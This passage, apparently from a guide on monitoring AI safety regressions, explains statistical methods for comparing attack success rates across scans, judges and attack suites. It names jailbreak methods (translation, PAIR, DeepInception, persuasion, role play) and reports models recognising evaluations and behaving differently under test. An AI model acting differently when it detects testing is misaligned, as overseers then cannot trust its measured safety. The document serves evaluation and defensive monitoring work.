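McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, uses only the 22 prompts whose outcome flipped. If the system hasn't changed, a prompt with success probability p is as likely to flip from safe to unsafe, with probability (1 − p)p, as from unsafe to safe, with probability p(1 − p), so each flip is like a fair coin toss. The chance of 17 or more heads in 22 tosses is 0.85%. Doubling it to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.017, so the paired test detects a regression that the unpaired test missed.

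The size of the rise also matters. With b prompts newly unsafe and c newly safe, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 2.3 points here. The 95% interval for the rise runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 points, so the bank has good evidence of a regression but only a rough idea of how large it is.

McNemar's test finds no regression if roughly as many verdicts change in one direction as in the other. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed problems twice. The model rejected nine the first time and eight the second. Seven verdicts changed, four in one direction and three in the other, and the test gave a p-value of 1.

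In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version of the test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. They gave 25,282 benchmark questions to Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating the same run, or moving it to different hardware or software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of outcomes, and the test correctly detected no significant drop in accuracy. Storing the model's working memory at lower precision changed 9% of outcomes and cut accuracy by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

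The paper also claims that the method can confidently identify a drop of 0.3 points, but the evidence for this is weaker. The three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076 for that drop. The paper's rule raises an alarm if any of the three is below 0.05, so its false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Limiting that rate to 5% would require a p-value below about 0.017, and none was that low. Safety scans are also much smaller. If 9% of outcomes flip, a suite of 200 prompts has a standard error of about 2.1 points.

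Kübler and colleagues recommend saving money by removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since these add no signal. In their ten trial runs of one benchmark, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never changed outcome. But when they compressed the model, between 11% and 14% of the flips came from questions they would have removed. This is a greater problem for a safety scan because most of its stable prompts are ones the model always refuses, and the model will start answering those prompts if an update removes a safeguard.

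### Several runs of each prompt

If the bank runs each prompt several times, it can subtract the prompt's old success rate from its new one. A prompt that worked once in five runs before the update and four times in five afterwards contributes a difference of 0.6. The estimated rise is the average difference, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts, not runs. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for scores like these, which take more than two values. Because the data are paired, each permutation swaps the old and new results of a random set of prompts instead of shuffling results across prompts.

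In an example with 198 questions, Miller estimates that running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. The gain would be smaller for most safety suites, because the example assumes that many questions have middling success rates.

A team might also lower the model's temperature to reduce the noise, but Miller advises against this. If an attack prompt works 40% of the time at the temperature customers use, the model may always refuse it at temperature zero. The scan would then be more repeatable but would miss an attack that often works in practice.

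### How many prompts a comparison needs

For an unpaired test at the two-sided 5% level with 80% power, the number of prompts in each scan is approximately

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the ASRs before and after and m is their average. For a rise from 10% to 15%, this gives 686. The bank's weekly scans of 700 prompts had 97% power against the same rise, but that example assumed that the bank already knew the old ASR precisely and used a one-sided test.

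For a paired test, the number depends on the share of prompts that flip, f, and the rise, d:

n = (1.96 × √f + 0.842 × √(f − d²))² / d²

The table assumes that a quarter of the prompts that worked in the first scan fail by chance in the second. This was the average in the earlier example suite, where 20 prompts worked half the time and 10 always worked.

| ASR before | ASR after | Prompts per scan, unpaired | Prompts per scan, paired |
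|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 199 | 116 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 | 312 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,841 | 1,372 |
| 1% | 5% | 285 | 219 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 | 1,175 |

Even with pairing, a suite of 200 prompts can reliably detect only one change in the table, the doubling from 10% to 20%. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes more than a thousand prompts, even though that increase would help an attacker who can retry. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

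Published safety tests are often much smaller. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small open models and measured how their behaviour changed. The test of harmful requests had 35 questions, too few to reliably detect shifts smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. One model refused 87% of the requests originally and 79% after training on correct medical advice. That 8-point drop could be a serious loss of safety, but it was too small to distinguish from noise.

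Kaplan also checked the method on unchanged models by having each of 40 configurations answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases on one test, one on another and none on the harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two on each test. A deployer can run the same check on its own scans with only a few extra runs. If the check produces many more false alarms than expected, the procedure has a source of noise that the formula leaves out, such as changes in server load.

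### Testing many categories

Breaking an ASR down by category multiplies the chances of a false alarm. If the bank tests 20 categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

if the tests are independent. The real figure would be lower with exact tests on small categories, because the possible p-values are so far apart that the false alarm rate of each test is usually well under 5%.

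The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each category needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% but greatly reduces power. In a two-sided McNemar test, a category would need at least ten flips, even if all of them were from safe to unsafe. In a category with only ten prompts, every prompt would have to flip.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/20 and reports a regression for every p-value up to the largest one that passes. On average, no more than 5% of the regressions it reports should be false.

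Suppose the four smallest of the 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006 and 0.04. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni. The first two are significant under Holm, since 0.0026 is just below 0.05/19. The first three are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, since 0.006 is below 3 × 0.05/20, or 0.0075. Large studies often use Benjamini-Hochberg, the most lenient of the three. For example, *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied it to 408 McNemar comparisons. It also suits a safety team that will rerun the flagged categories anyway, because a false lead adds little work. Holm is a better choice if an alarm will automatically take the product offline.

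In the bank's self-harm results from the first section, unsafe responses rose from one in March to six in April. If the prompt that got an unsafe response in March got another in April, five prompts became unsafe and none became safe, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5^5, or 0.0625. The increase is therefore not significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the other three categories. A sensible next step would be to run the fifty self-harm prompts several more times.

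The bank may first want to know whether the model has become worse in any category. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to check this with a single test. Pooling all the flips works best if the regression affects every category. If it affects only one, taking the category with the most extreme result works better, with a simulation to find how often chance would produce a maximum that large. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from all the categories, falls between the two. For safety scans, the maximum is a useful addition to the overall ASR because a change to one filter may affect only one kind of harm.

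### Adding up evidence from a series of scans

When a team has scanned for months, comparing only the last two scans wastes most of the data. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that teams should monitor deployed models with statistical process control, a set of methods developed for repeated measurements such as those in a factory. It suggests tracking refusal behaviour, among other properties. The paper reports no experiments, but the methods are old and well understood.

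The simplest test is a control chart. The team estimates the average ASR of the unchanged system and the standard deviation between scans, σ, and raises an alarm if a scan is more than 3σ above the average. This is also a fixed threshold, but it accounts for noise. The team still checks each scan separately, so several slightly high results in a row don't raise an alarm.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up. After each scan, the new sum is

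S = max(0, previous S + ASR − average − k)

The allowance k is usually half of σ, and the alarm sounds when the sum S exceeds a limit h, often 5σ. If the system hasn't changed, subtracting k at each scan pulls S back towards zero, but after a lasting rise of more than k, S tends to grow with every scan.

In this example, the average is 10% and σ is two points, so k is 1 and h is 10. An update raises the true ASR after the fourth scan.

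| Scan | ASR | ASR − 11 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 13% | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 14% | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 12% | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 15% | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 13% | 2 | 12, alarm |

No scan reaches the control chart's limit of 16%, but the CUSUM raises an alarm on the ninth scan. The CUSUM was last at zero on the fourth scan, which gives a rough date for the change.

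The average number of scans before an alarm is easy to calculate for a control chart. After a rise of 1σ, each scan has to be another 2σ above its new average to trigger the alarm. This has a probability of 0.0228, so it takes 1/0.0228, or about 44 scans, on average. For a CUSUM, a standard approximation is

average number of scans = (exp(−2ab) + 2ab − 1) / (2a²)

where a is the rise minus the allowance and b is h + 1.166σ, all in units of σ. With a = 0.5 and b = 6.166, this gives about ten.

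| Lasting rise in the ASR | Scans to an alarm, 3σ chart | Scans to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | about 940 |
| 0.5σ | 161 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6 | 4 |
| 3σ | 2 | 2 to 3 |

The CUSUM detects small rises several times faster than the control chart and raises fewer false alarms. The control chart is as good or slightly better at detecting large jumps, so a team could use both, though this would produce some extra false alarms.

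A CUSUM also helps with small, frequent scans. When the bank scanned 100 prompts a day and judged each scan alone, it took about 14.6 days to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. With a σ of three points, a CUSUM would take about five days. Counts of rare events are skewed towards high values, so false alarms would be somewhat more frequent than the table shows. At an ASR of around 1%, the skew is too strong for these formulas, and a CUSUM designed for counts would work better.

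The CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the true average is only σ/4 higher than the bank believes, the time between false alarms falls from about 940 scans to about 140. An average of 16 scans has a standard error of σ/4, so a baseline from a handful of scans is too uncertain. If the bank accepts an update that has changed the ASR, it has to estimate a new baseline and restart the sum.

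### Looking at the results more than once

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the team fixes the amount of data in advance. Suppose that the bank scans 200 new prompts after an update, finds no significant rise, adds another 200 and tests all the data again, intending to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. The overall false alarm rate is about 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. Without a limit on the number of tests, a false alarm will eventually happen.

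Anytime-valid tests let a team check the results as often as it likes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes the idea as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and makes bets that are fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. A team that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the entire series.

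Suppose the bank knows that its daily suite of 25 prompts has had an average ASR of 10%, and it wants to detect a rise to 20%. It multiplies the wealth by 0.20/0.10, or 2, for each unsafe response and by 0.80/0.90, or 0.889, for each safe one. The bet is fair if the ASR is still 10%, because 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.889 = 1.

| Day | Unsafe responses out of 25 | Multiplier for the day | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
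| 1 | 5 | 3.03 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.83 | 27.9, alarm |

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that a running product of likelihood ratios like this one is equivalent to the sequential test Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, except that Wald's test can also stop early to accept that nothing has changed.

The wealth after any scan is an e-value. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another, so a team can average over categories without a multiple-testing correction. Testing many categories still makes a regression in one of them harder to detect. If one of 20 categories has regressed and the wealth in the others is close to zero, that category's wealth has to reach 400 to bring the average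 up to 20.

Another drawback of betting is that the wealth shrinks while nothing is wrong. After 30 quiet days, the bank's wealth would typically be about one trillionth, and a regression to 20% would then take about four weeks to detect, instead of about three days from a fresh start. The bank can prevent this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then becomes a form of CUSUM, with a different guarantee. If the alarm is set at a wealth of 1,000, for example, false alarms would be at least 1,000 scans apart on average.

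The bank also has to choose which ASR to bet on. If the ASR rises only to 12%, a bettor who expects 20% will still tend to lose wealth, and the test may never raise an alarm.

### The behavioural-shift auditing test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this last problem by learning the bet from the data. The test sends each prompt to both the old and the new model, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1, for toxicity as an example. A small neural network, φ, looks for a pattern that separates the old scores from the new. For each prompt, the test multiplies the wealth by

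(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

The network trains only on earlier batches, so it can't be fitted to the answers it bets on next. The test reports a change when the wealth from these bets reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate. For a 5% rate, that threshold is 20.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference between the two models that the team is willing to ignore. When it is zero, any difference in the distribution of scores counts. A positive ε subtracts a small amount from the return on every bet, so the wealth grows only if the difference is large enough to outweigh the subtraction. Richter and colleagues measure the difference as the largest average gap between φ(old score) and φ(new score) that any allowed network can produce. This gap has no obvious unit for toxicity scores. With a judge that scores only 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, however, the limits on φ mean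 that the gap cannot exceed the change in the ASR, so an ε of 0.05 would tolerate any change of up to five percentage points.

Richter and colleagues tested the method with no tolerance by weakening the safety training of three small open models and saving ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the change in nearly 80% of cases even for the Llama 3 version closest to the original, and larger changes took fewer samples to detect. The false alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%.

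The version of the test with a tolerance compared Llama 3 with five copies that had further training on unrelated tasks. The tolerance, ε, ranged from 0.0038, the measured difference between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, to 0.076, its difference from a version trained to refuse less. With 4,000 samples and a low tolerance, the test detected all five copies every time. As ε approached a copy's true difference from Llama 3, the test detected that copy less often, as it should.

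The paper's claim that the test can detect changes with hundreds of prompts holds for large changes. In a comparison of translation quality between two quite different models, about 100 samples were nearly always enough. Detecting subtler changes in toxicity took up to thousands of samples, similar to the ordinary sample sizes above. The test's advantage is that it can stop early when a change is large, and the team doesn't have to guess the sample size in advance.

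Richter and colleagues also reran an ordinary two-sample test after every batch to show the danger of repeated testing. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs on each of two models and none on the third, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for their own test. With 24 runs per model, 8.3% is two runs and 4.2% is one, so this experiment is much weaker evidence against repeated testing than the mathematical argument.

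The test would alert the bank even if the model had become safer, because it detects changes in either direction. It isn't designed to find a very narrow change, such as a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave. Setting ε is also awkward when the scores are continuous. As Richter and colleagues used more data to estimate the difference between two models, the estimate kept growing.

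The test also needs a fresh answer from the old model for every prompt. If the provider has withdrawn that model, the bank can use stored answers, but only once each. Comparing every new scan with the same old one would repeat the old scan's random errors. If the baseline was slightly lower than usual by chance, an unchanged system would look worse every time, and the wealth could keep growing. A team that expects to lose access to a model could run the suite many times beforehand and save the answers.

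### Showing that a model is no worse

A scan that detects no regression may be too small to find one. To show that an updated model is acceptably safe, a team has to run a non-inferiority test. The team chooses a margin, the largest rise in the failure rate it could accept, and then tests whether the true rise is probably smaller. The update passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise is below the margin.

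The two questions have separate answers, as these four results show for a margin of three points.

| Interval for the rise in the ASR | Regression detected? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 points | No | Yes |
| −2 to 6 points | No | No |
| 0.5 to 2.5 points | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 7 points | Yes | No |

Suppose the bank's ASR rises from 20 successes in 200 to 22, with seven prompts newly unsafe and five newly safe. The rise is one point, with a standard error of 1.7 points. A non-inferiority test usually takes the upper end of a 90% interval, which falls below the true rise about 5% of the time. The bank therefore adds 1.645 standard errors to the one-point rise and gets 3.8 points. It can rule out a rise of four points, but not one of three.

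If the system really hasn't changed and 5% of prompts flip by chance, the number of prompts needed to show this with 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.05 / margin²

A margin of two points takes about 770 prompts. Halving the margin takes four times as many, so a margin of one point takes about 3,100.

When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan reports a similar figure, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. Readers can then decide whether that range is narrow enough. Kaplan used five points either way as the threshold for "no effect" when planning the experiments, but acknowledges not formally fixing it before taking the measurements. A team that chooses its margin after seeing the results can nearly always find one that lets the update pass.

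The conclusion also applies only to the configuration the team tested. In one of Kaplan's experiments, three-quarters of the answers in a model's training data were subtly harmful medical advice. When the model could reason before answering, it scored 1.2 points worse on a test of self-interested behaviour than after training on correct advice alone, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points worse to 1.4 points better. It would have passed a regression test that allowed a drop of up to five points, but with reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points worse.

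A margin of two percentage points may be reasonable for a system with an ASR of 10%, but it would let an ASR of 1% triple. Small rises can also add up. If the bank compares each update only with the previous version, five rises of just under two points could take the ASR from 10% to nearly 20% without any update failing the test. The bank can prevent this by also comparing every update with the version it originally approved.

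## Keeping scans comparable as attacks, judges and models change

The tests in the previous section account for random error but not systematic error, which pushes every result in the same direction. If the bank switches to a suite of more effective attacks, its ASR will rise whether the suite has 200 prompts or 20,000. A larger sample makes this misleading rise look more convincing, because it reduces random error but not systematic error.

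### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both figures estimate the same kind of quantity. An ASR from ten tries per prompt measures something different from an ASR from one try, much as a two-year survival rate for one drug differs from a three-year rate for another. The second, measurement validity, is that each figure estimates its quantity accurately, which depends on the prompts and the judge.

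Researchers do not agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the criteria of seven jailbreak studies. One study counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Another uses a language model to judge whether the response directly answers the harmful prompt, and a third scores responses from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policy. A rambling answer with no useful information could pass the first test and fail the other two.

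To measure how much the choice matters, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. The table gives the average ASR over the three models for four of the attacks.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
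| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (a science-fiction story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two of the scoring methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final responses to the translation attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Those 31 contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful. The study has no human labels for the other responses, so its results can't establish which judge is most accurate overall. Some of the gap between methods also comes from how each one chose among several responses to the same request.

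Another ranking reversed when the number of responses allowed per request changed. An attack that rewrites the prompt beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When both could generate at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

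Changing the number of tries, the definition of success or the prompts therefore starts a new trend line. A team can sometimes use stored data to continue the old one. For example, if the bank moves from one try per prompt to five and records every result, it can continue the old series by counting only the first try.

### Why a frozen suite ages

A frozen suite makes the cleanest comparison because both scans use the same prompts. If the judge and settings are also unchanged, any difference must come from the system or run-to-run noise. The drawback is that attackers change their prompts.

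In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, which must have been because the prompts changed.

This is good evidence that the attacks in circulation change over time, but it doesn't show that the newer ones worked better against the models. Piet and colleagues also had to reconstruct part of the timeline by sampling jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where people shared them, giving more weight to those with more votes. All the data come from 2023, when many attacks were role-playing scripts that people copied from one another. Attackers may change their methods faster now.

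Most of the shift was gradual. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks instead of 4%. They warn that this retraining fails against completely new techniques. A scanning team could reasonably add current attacks every month or two to keep up with gradual change, and test new techniques as soon as they appear.

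A frozen suite can also become so well known that developers patch their models against it, which pushes the ASR down. NVIDIA argues that no stored set of prompts can show that a model is secure, because the range of possible attacks is infinite. A low ASR therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, but a rising ASR is still informative. If prompts that the model used to refuse start working, patching can't be the reason, and anyone who finds the prompts online can use them.

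The attack success rate (ASR) can rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Some "harmful" prompts in published suites are borderline or plainly acceptable, and a provider may decide that its model has been refusing them unnecessarily. Answering them makes the model more useful but also raises the ASR. Someone should read the newly successful responses before the bank calls the rise a regression.

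A fall in ASR is harder to interpret, because the provider may have patched only the published prompts. One way to check is to write half of the frozen suite privately and never publish it. Suppose both halves had an ASR of 12%, and after an update the public half drops to 3% and the private half to 11%. The provider has probably trained against the public prompts or very similar ones, and the bank's customers are hardly any safer from an attacker who writes new prompts.

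### Two tracks and an overlap run

A refreshed suite keeps up with current attacks, but a change in its results can come from either the model or the test. Teams usually run it alongside the frozen suite and plot the two as separate lines.

The bank can make the refreshed track less erratic by changing only part of each prompt. Many jailbreaks consist of a reusable exploit, such as a role-playing script, followed by a particular harmful request. Piet and colleagues built a monitoring system that separates the two and tries the exploit with other harmful requests. If the bank keeps its fifty requests per category and attaches new exploits to them, the categories and the judge's instructions can stay the same.

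Eventually the frozen suite will become dated and the bank will want to retire it. Before it does, it should do an overlap run, scanning the same model with the old and new suites at about the same time. In this example, that happens in July.

| Scan | Old suite | New suite | Old-suite equivalent, by subtraction | Old-suite equivalent, by odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8% | | | |
| April | 9% | | | |
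| July | 10% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| October | | 20% | 14% | 12.7% |
| Following January | | 13% | 7% | 8.0% |

Without the overlap run, the bank would see only that the ASR doubled from 10% in July to 20% in October. The run shows that six of those ten points came from the new suite and the other four, the rise from 16% to 20%, came from the system.

The bank can link the two series by using the odds of success, ASR/(1 − ASR). In July the odds were 0.111 on the old suite and 0.190 on the new one, or 1.71 times as high. Dividing the October odds of 0.25 by 1.71 gives 0.146, which corresponds to an ASR of 12.7%. Subtracting six points from each later result is simpler but fails at low values, where a result of 5% on the new suite would become −1%.

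The two methods disagree by more than a point in October, and the data don't show which is right. Both depend on July's relation between the two suites holding for later models. The bank can test this by running both suites on an older pinned version, if one is still online. If April's model scores 9% on the old suite and about 15% on the new one, the link looks reasonable. If it scores 9% and 10%, the new attacks probably exploit a weakness specific to July's model, and the bank should start a new trend line without linking it to the old one.

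If the bank builds the new suite from prompts that succeeded against July's model, the overlap run needs fresh responses, because those first successes overstate how well the prompts work.

An error in the link then affects every later value. With 500 prompts in each suite and one run of each, run-to-run noise gives the six-point gap a standard error of up to 2.1 points. Five runs of each suite would cut the standard error to less than one point. The extra runs are easy to justify because the bank needs them only when it changes suites.

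### Replacing the judge

The judge is often a language model as well, and its provider can update or retire it. Suppose that 6% of the assistant's responses are unsafe, and that this never changes. The old judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The new judge catches 95% but wrongly flags 5%. By the formula from the first section, the reported ASRs are

old judge: 0.90 × 0.06 + 0.02 × 0.94 = 7.3%

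new judge: 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94 = 10.4%

About 2.8 of the 3.1 extra points are false positives, because safe responses far outnumber unsafe ones. If the bank compared two scans of 200 prompts each, an unpaired test would typically give a p-value of about 0.27, and the bank would probably ignore the rise. With 2,000 prompts per scan, the p-value would be about 0.0005, and the bank would be almost certain that the model had regressed, even though it had not.

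The remedy is to have both judges score the same stored responses, which Nguyen and colleagues also require for any fair comparison of judges. The responses don't change, so any difference in scores can come only from the judges. The results for the 2,000 responses in this example might look like this.

| Verdicts | Responses | Actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say unsafe | 120 | 104 |
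| Only the old judge says unsafe | 26 | 4 |
| Only the new judge says unsafe | 88 | 10 |
| Neither says unsafe | 1,766 | 2 |

The bank has the middle column immediately but can fill in the last column only after people read the responses. It makes sense to read all 114 responses on which the judges disagree. Of the 88 that only the new judge flagged, 78 turn out to be safe, which explains the apparent regression.

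People should also read a random sample from the other two rows, since both judges can make the same mistake. The last row is harder to check because a sample of 200 will most likely contain no unsafe responses. That result would still be compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 1.5%, or about 26 missed responses in the whole row.

Reviewers' time is better spent on responses that aren't plain refusals. When Huang and colleagues built a set of 330 hand-labelled responses for testing judges, they left out responses with phrases such as "I'm sorry" because nearly any judge can handle those. Their own judge, which removes irrelevant text from a response before scoring it, matched 97% of the labels. They also wrote the labelling rule, so agreement may be lower on another team's labels.

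Once the bank has rescored the July responses, it should use the new judge's 10.4% as the baseline for later scans. It can also correct for the judge's errors by solving the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 6% for both judges. But the correction needs accurate error rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues show that these can differ between systems even when the judge's overall accuracy does not. In their example, two systems both give unsafe responses half the time, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each system's responses. The measured ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge labels more of the first system's safe responses as unsafe and misses more of the second system's unsafe responses. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target. After a model update, the bank should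 hand-check some of the new model's responses as well as the old one's.

Rescoring stored responses only partly solves the problem for attacks that depend on the judge's verdicts. PAIR, for example, rewrites a prompt in response to each verdict and stops when the judge scores a response as a successful attack. A different judge would have led to different prompts, so the stored responses show only part of the effect of changing judges. The bank would need to rerun these attacks with the new judge, ideally on the same version of the model.

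A provider can also update the judge without notice. To detect this, the bank could keep a calibration set of a few hundred stored responses with human labels and have the judge score them again at every scan. If the judge wrongly flagged six of 300 safe responses in July and 15 in August, and random variation between runs doesn't explain the increase, the bank should investigate the judge before it investigates the model.

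### Slices

Even when the suite and judge stay the same, the team has to decide which results to track. The result of a single prompt is too unreliable, and the total can hide a failure that affects only a few prompts. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) takes up an earlier recommendation to divide the tests into related groups, called slices, and to fail an update if any slice does worse than before.

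The bank's prompts can be grouped by harm category, but also by features that cut across those categories. Suppose that 40 of the 200 prompts use role play, ten in each category, and that an update weakens the model's resistance to it. Ten role-play prompts change from safe to unsafe, and none change from unsafe to safe. Among the other 160 prompts, noise causes six changes in each direction.

| Group | Newly unsafe | Newly safe | Two-sided p-value |
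|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 prompts | 16 | 6 | 0.052 |
| The 40 role-play prompts | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |

Each harm category would have about four newly unsafe prompts and one or two newly safe ones, a difference far from statistically significant. The regression is clear only in the role-play slice. The bank has to define that slice before it looks at the results, because anyone who checks enough groups of prompts will find one that got worse by chance.

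Failing an update whenever any slice does worse is too strict when results are noisy. The previous section's corrections for multiple tests apply to slices as well as categories.

CASPER finds slices automatically, with the aim of running fewer tests after each change. It looks for slices in which the tests resemble one another and mostly pass or mostly fail together, so that a few of them can represent the rest. The procedure has four steps:

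1. Run the whole suite on the old version and keep the logs.
2. Calculate ten measures of how the system worked on each test, such as the share of its steps that it spent checking its own changes.
3. Start with random divisions of the suite, then repeatedly combine and alter them, keeping those whose slices have consistent results, similar measures within each slice and large differences between slices.
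4. After an update, run a few tests from each slice. A model trained on the old logs estimates how much likelier failure has become, and the team runs the slices with the largest increases first.

Muse and colleagues tried this on AI agents that fix software bugs. The slices had more consistent results than groups from two standard clustering methods, and the tests within them were at least about as similar to one another. CASPER also ranked regressed slices higher than a random ordering did, for every dataset and testing budget. But a random ordering is easy to beat, and a team with some idea of what the update changed might do nearly as well by judgement.

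CASPER would need some adapting for safety scans, because its measures come from long logs of an agent's actions, and a chat assistant that refuses in one sentence leaves almost nothing to measure. It would be better suited to scans of agents that use tools. Testing only a few representatives is also risky, because an update might weaken the model's refusals for only some of the prompts in a slice. A team that uses CASPER to save money between full scans should keep the same slices from one version to the next, since results from new slices would not be comparable with earlier ones.

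### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently in it. Let r be the share of test prompts that the model recognises. The scan then reports

ASR = r × ASR when recognised + (1 − r) × ASR when not recognised

Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time when the model recognises a test and 12% when it does not. An old version that recognises 30% of the prompts will have an ASR of 9.6%, and a new version that recognises 80% will have an ASR of 5.6%. If neither version mistakes real attackers for testers, both fail 12% of the time in use. The lower ASR could even hide a regression. If the new version's failure rate in use had risen to 18%, its ASR would be 6.8%, still well below the old version's.

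Models seem to be recognising tests more often, though this is difficult to measure. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. The share of interactions in which the model disclosed this awareness fell from 11% to 2.3%, so a team that counted only these disclosures would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

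OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists three methods: fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that fixed tests are useful for comparing models and finding regressions, but that a company can overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use if the model recognises the test. More capable models are better at noticing synthetic data and inconsistent tool responses, so a newer model may recognise a test that seemed realistic to an older one. A fixed test suite can therefore become less valid even if nobody has patched a model against it and attackers still use the same methods.

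The effect does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test. Infobae reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether coding agents respect warnings. In 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 23% of real ones, the models said in their reasoning that they were being tested.

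Models' beliefs about the test's purpose affected their results more than whether they recognised that they were being tested. Agents that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation directly, telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The real cases only approximately matched the test, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

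In a trend, a new version could therefore score better or worse simply because it infers a different purpose for the test. The bank can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every result, because neither the size nor the direction of the change is predictable.

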